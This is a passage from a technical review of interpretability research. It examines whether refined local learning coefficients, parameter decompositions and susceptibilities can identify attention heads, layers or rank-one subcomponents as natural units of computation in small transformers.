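The full model's curve is mostly the loss curve upside down, and its correlation with the negative of the checkpoint's loss is 0.99. The chains damage the model so badly that the average loss along them is roughly the same at every checkpoint, between 9 and 10 per closing bracket. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give 10.8. The coefficient is based on this average minus the checkpoint's own loss, so it rises as the checkpoint's loss falls. This explanation fits much less well after step 2,000, so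 it mainly accounts for the large early rise.

For single components, the SGLD estimates are more informative. They correlate with how well a probe in layer 2 can read the distance to the last unmatched opener (0.46 after the usual controls), which none of the local quantities does. But changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next have a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimates share a slow trend with this feature and don't indicate when it forms. The estimates also correlate with the quartic coefficient (0.50), which suggests that they respond to how the loss behaves far from the trained weights.

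An informal forum experiment from 2026 on a toy network also gives reason to doubt that changes in a whole-network LLC reveal a new circuit. The network had to store sparse features in two dimensions, and in the standard setting it sometimes jumps suddenly to using both dimensions fully. The LLC drifted about three times as much in another setting, where no reorganization took place. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random points, but only about a quarter of the 20 runs had one. The experiment is unreviewed, and the size of the drift may depend on the scale of the loss, so this evidence deserves little weight.

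The LLC can also stay level while a network reorganizes. In the two-head sorting network of *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, the attention patterns settle into clear triangular regions long after the LLC has stopped changing.

Few other estimates for single layers or MLPs appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have estimated whole-model LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but these can't show which component is responsible for a change. *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions* estimates coefficients for single features found by a sparse autoencoder. This exploratory project does not test whether the coefficient of a head or MLP follows its causal role.

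The answer therefore rests largely on one study of one training run and one artificial task, and there is no sign that the study has been peer reviewed. Ji and colleagues repeated the main measurement on a new set of bracket strings for 33 components and again found a correlation of 0.55 between changes in the trace and changes in the effect of ablation. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the particular strings, but both sets come from the same generator and use the same checkpoints. Repeating the study on the induction heads of a second model, with natural text and the units fixed in advance, would be a much stronger test.

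## Are single heads and layers the right units to measure?

To compute a refined LLC, one has to choose which weights may vary, and the definition gives no guidance on the choice. Wang and colleagues chose attention heads, and Ji and colleagues chose heads and MLPs, because the architecture already separates them. Three claims about such a component are easy to confuse:

- **It has a measurable complexity.** This is true of any set of weights, even every tenth weight in the network, as long as the trained weights are at a minimum when only that set varies.
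- **Its curve reflects a function.** This is an empirical claim. The main evidence is that heads of the same type follow similar curves during training.
- **It is a natural unit of the computation.** For this to be true, the boundary of the component has to match the boundary of a function.

The second claim can be true when the third is false. If two heads each implement half of a function, both curves may rise as the function forms, and a clustering algorithm may group the heads together, even though neither head implements the whole function.

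### The case for heads

The architecture gives one good reason to treat heads as units. Each head in the two-layer network compares tokens using 32 internal dimensions. The key matrix can undo any mixing of these dimensions in the query matrix, so any way of dividing them depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The division between heads does not depend on such a choice, since mixing dimensions from two heads generally changes the predictions because each head computes its own attention pattern.

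Many heads also have recognizable functions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers into learned units and finds that only about 25% of them span several heads. It also notes that a single head usually implements induction.

Heads are also easy to follow over time. Head 1:6 is the same set of weights at every checkpoint, so its curve can be plotted without matching heads between checkpoints. The head in the same position in another training run needn't be the same type, but Wang and colleagues found the same types of head in all four of their runs and could compare the curves by type.

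Whole layers are harder to justify as units. A layer contains any function that its heads share, but it also combines heads that do unrelated things, such as the induction and multigram heads in layer 1 of the two-layer network. No single layer contains the whole induction circuit, because the circuit also needs a previous-token head in the layer below.

### Functions that do not fit the boundaries

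Some heads do more than one thing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites a 2023 study by Janiak and colleagues in which one head of a four-layer transformer performed different functions in different contexts. Ablating such a head disrupts all its functions at once. According to the review, this problem appears to get worse in larger models. If so, results from a 3-million-parameter network would be a poor guide to larger ones.

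Several heads can also share a function, as the eight layer-0 heads in Pythia-1B do. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes second-layer heads that appear to do the same thing on average but can have quite different attention patterns on a given sequence. Their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, but it shows how averaging over many texts can hide a division of labor.

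We cannot tell from a head's LLC how many functions the head has. Suppose half the training text is prose and half is code, and a head has two weights, u and v, each measured as the difference from its trained value. In one version of the head, u matters only for prose and v only for code. In the other, both weights serve a single function used equally on all text.

| | Two functions | One function |
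|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss on prose | u² | ½(u² + v²) |
| Rise in loss on code | v² | ½(u² + v²) |
| Average rise | ½(u² + v²) | ½(u² + v²) |
| LLC on all text | 1 | 1 |
| LLC on prose alone | 1/2 | 1 |

The average losses are identical, so every estimate on the full data is the same for both heads at every temperature. The data-refined LLC distinguishes the two heads, but only because we already knew to separate prose from code. If the head's function had differed between questions and statements instead, this comparison could have missed it.

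A head's LLC, high or low, also doesn't show whether the head is the right unit to measure. A set made from half of head 1:6 and half of head 1:7 would have a valid LLC too. Estimating curves for mixed sets like this would be a useful control. If those curves clustered by function as well as the curves of real heads do, the clustering would be no evidence that heads are natural units.

### Dividing the weights by what they do

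An alternative is to let the network's behavior determine the units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a decomposition of the weights of a language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters.

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices plus a small remainder. Each rank-one matrix, or subcomponent, reads one direction of the matrix's input and writes to one direction of its output.
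2. Train a second network to predict how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Shrink the unnecessary subcomponents, both by random amounts and by amounts chosen to do the most damage, and penalize any change in the model's predictions.
4. Add penalties that keep the number of necessary subcomponents small and discourage subcomponents that are needed on many different tokens.

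Ablating one component at a time misses components that can replace each other. Step 3 avoids this by testing combinations, so it has to mark at least one component of such a pair as necessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 are used. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each token. The decomposition is only approximate. Keeping just the subcomponents with non-zero importance raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. A stronger search also finds many damaging combinations. The divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 with 20 steps of optimization and 25 with 160.

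### Do the subcomponents respect heads?

In this model, the query matrices of a layer's six heads form a single 768 × 768 matrix, with 128 rows for each head. A query subcomponent can therefore have weights in one head or in all six. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the size of each subcomponent's weights in each head of layer 1. None of the query or key subcomponents is confined to one head, and most have non-zero weights in every head.

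They describe this as only indirect evidence that the heads compute something together. The subcomponents span all the heads by default, so small weights in a head may have no function there. The method may also merge separate functions. If six heads respond to the same input direction but serve six different functions, one rank-one matrix can represent all six responses, and using one subcomponent instead of six reduces the penalty in step 4.

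An intervention provides better evidence. Head 1:1 is this model's clearest previous-token head and puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, but several other heads in the layer also attend to that token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed a single query subcomponent, number 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on this attention.

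This is strong evidence that one piece of the query matrix controls previous-token attention in several heads. But the comparison with the other subcomponents is less fair than it looks, because subcomponent 316 is the largest and is necessary at 96.7% of tokens. Removing a random piece of the same size from the matrix would be a better control.

The same experiment also gives some support to treating heads as units. Bushnaq and colleagues found what they consider weak evidence that the heads involved in previous-token attention mostly read different information from one another in the tokens they attend to. If this is right, these heads share a rule for which token to attend to, in their query and key matrices, but collect different information through their value and output matrices. Whether they count as separate units would then depend on which pair of matrices one studies.

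Other subcomponents fit more closely within single heads. Query subcomponent 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and it matters mainly after "it" or "there", as in "there is". Most of its weight is in head 1:3, with a smaller share in 1:5 and very little elsewhere. An LLC for head 1:3 would include most of this function, along with everything else the head does.

Subcomponents do not always correspond to single functions either. Subcomponent 316 helps the heads attend to recent tokens when paired with one key subcomponent, and to punctuation and line breaks when paired with another. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that one subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They added the penalty on frequent use partly to prevent this.

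### What an LLC for a subcomponent would require

Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. The refined LLC is an obvious candidate, but no published work appears to have estimated it for a subcomponent of this kind. Doing so would require several choices that do not arise for heads.

A subcomponent's LLC depends on which of its parameters may vary. If only its strength can change, there is one free parameter, and the LLC is 1/2 whenever the loss rises quadratically with it. Almost every subcomponent would then have the same LLC. Letting both of the subcomponent's vectors vary would be more informative. For a query subcomponent, the two vectors contain 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, but doubling one vector and halving the other leaves the rank-one matrix unchanged, so the LLC could be at most 1,535/2 = 767.5.

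As with a head's value and output matrices, this rescaling affects the estimate, which depends on how one divides the subcomponent's size between the two vectors. A simple convention would be to give them equal lengths, which one would have to do for every subcomponent before comparing their estimates.

Subcomponents overlap in a way that heads do not. Suppose two subcomponents of one matrix are u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, where each reads from its v direction and writes to its u direction. Adding a little of u₂ to u₁ changes the matrix by a multiple of u₂v₁ᵀ, and so does adding a little of v₁ to v₂. The same change to the network therefore counts as a change to either subcomponent. Each LLC is still well defined if everything else stays frozen, but their sum would be even less meaningful than it is for heads.

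The choice of data also matters more. Most subcomponents are necessary at only a small fraction of tokens, so they have little effect on the average loss. At ordinary sampling settings, their estimates could therefore be close to zero. One could compute the loss only at tokens where the subcomponent is necessary, using divergence from the model's own predictions as the loss so that the trained weights remain a minimum. The result would then depend on which tokens the second network selects.

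The sampling would be straightforward, because the gradient SGLD needs for the two vectors follows from the gradient for the whole matrix by the chain rule. Bushnaq and colleagues already suggest projecting training gradients onto subcomponents to see what each training step changes.

Subcomponents would be harder to follow through training than heads. The method decomposes a finished model, and the directions it finds may have no meaning at an early checkpoint. One could decompose every checkpoint separately, but would then have to match subcomponents between checkpoints. Being easier to follow is a serious practical advantage of heads, because the refined LLC has been most useful as a curve over training.

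### Choosing weights by the geometry of the loss

Other methods look for groups of weights in the loss landscape itself. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced a predecessor of Bushnaq and colleagues' method, explicitly connects this approach to the refined LLC. Its method looks for directions in weight space along which one can remove part of the weights on some inputs without changing the output, so the loss on those inputs is degenerate in those directions.

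This method finds the subsets of the data and the directions together, whereas the data-refined LLC starts from a chosen subset. In the example of the head with weights u and v, it would ideally identify u as unnecessary on code and v as unnecessary on prose, without anyone labeling the texts.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) also uses the local shape of the loss to search weight space for circuits that are active on only some inputs. Both methods use that shape to find units, whereas the refined LLC measures the complexity of a unit that someone has already chosen. The two approaches could be combined, but neither paper selects groups of weights by their learning coefficient.

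### Grouping heads by their responses to data

With susceptibilities, researchers can still measure single heads without assuming that each one is a unit of computation. Baker and colleagues compute them from draws restricted to one head, as for a weight-refined LLC, but get a separate value for each token instead of a single average.

In all four training runs, the second principal component of the heads' refined local learning coefficients separates the five heads linked to induction from the eleven multigram heads, even though the analysis uses no information about the heads' functions.

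The second component had to divide the heads into two groups, because it must be perpendicular to the first, which is nearly uniform across the heads. But eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, and the analysis produced the expected division in both layers.

Two heads with the same LLC may respond to a repeated phrase in opposite ways. Susceptibilities show this difference and the tokens responsible for it, which a single complexity value cannot do. They also don't just repeat what ablation shows, since Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss after ablation. The heads fell into the same groups in four runs, so the low correlation is unlikely to come from noise alone.

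The grouping explains little of the variance. It also comes from analyzing each layer separately, so the method does not connect heads across layers. Baker and colleagues make that connection by observing that the second component involves induction patterns in both layers.

The third component, which involves closing brackets, is less clear. Five heads have positive values in it, including the three bracket-matching heads (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) and 1:4. Baker and colleagues suggest that 1:4 may treat parts of web addresses as a kind of bracket, but it could also be responding to other patterns in the component.

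Later work groups tokens instead of heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes each token by its 16 susceptibilities, one for each head in the same two-layer network. *Towards Spectroscopy* does the same for Pythia-14M and finds 510 clusters of tokens to which the heads respond in similar ways. For example, slashes used for division fall into different clusters from slashes in dates and web addresses. About half of the clusters match features that sparse autoencoders found in the larger Pythia-70M, so many of the clusters probably reflect real patterns in what these models learn.

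A cluster describes a response across all the heads, so it can capture a pattern that several heads handle together. The method therefore depends less on heads being natural units. But the 510 clusters may not correspond to 510 separate functions in the model, because one mechanism may respond differently to different kinds of text.

This kind of analysis can't separate parts smaller than a head, because each head supplies only one column. But the susceptibility can be defined for any set of weights, so each head could have two columns, one for its query and key matrices and one for its value and output matrices. That would test whether heads often share an attention pattern while collecting different information, as Bushnaq and colleagues' results suggest. It would also double the number of sampling runs, and Baker and colleagues already name the need to sample each component separately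 as the main obstacle to studying larger models.

Correlating the losses on different texts across draws could test whether one head has several functions. In the example with prose and code, the head's susceptibility is zero for both kinds of text, whether the head has one function or two. But if one function serves both, each draw raises the loss on prose and code by the same amount, so the two rises are perfectly correlated, whereas they are uncorrelated if the head has a separate function for each. Baker and colleagues point out that covariances between the losses on two texts are a special case of susceptibilities, known as Bayesian influence functions. Computing them from draws restricted to one head could show which predictions depend on the same weights, without first sorting the text into categories.
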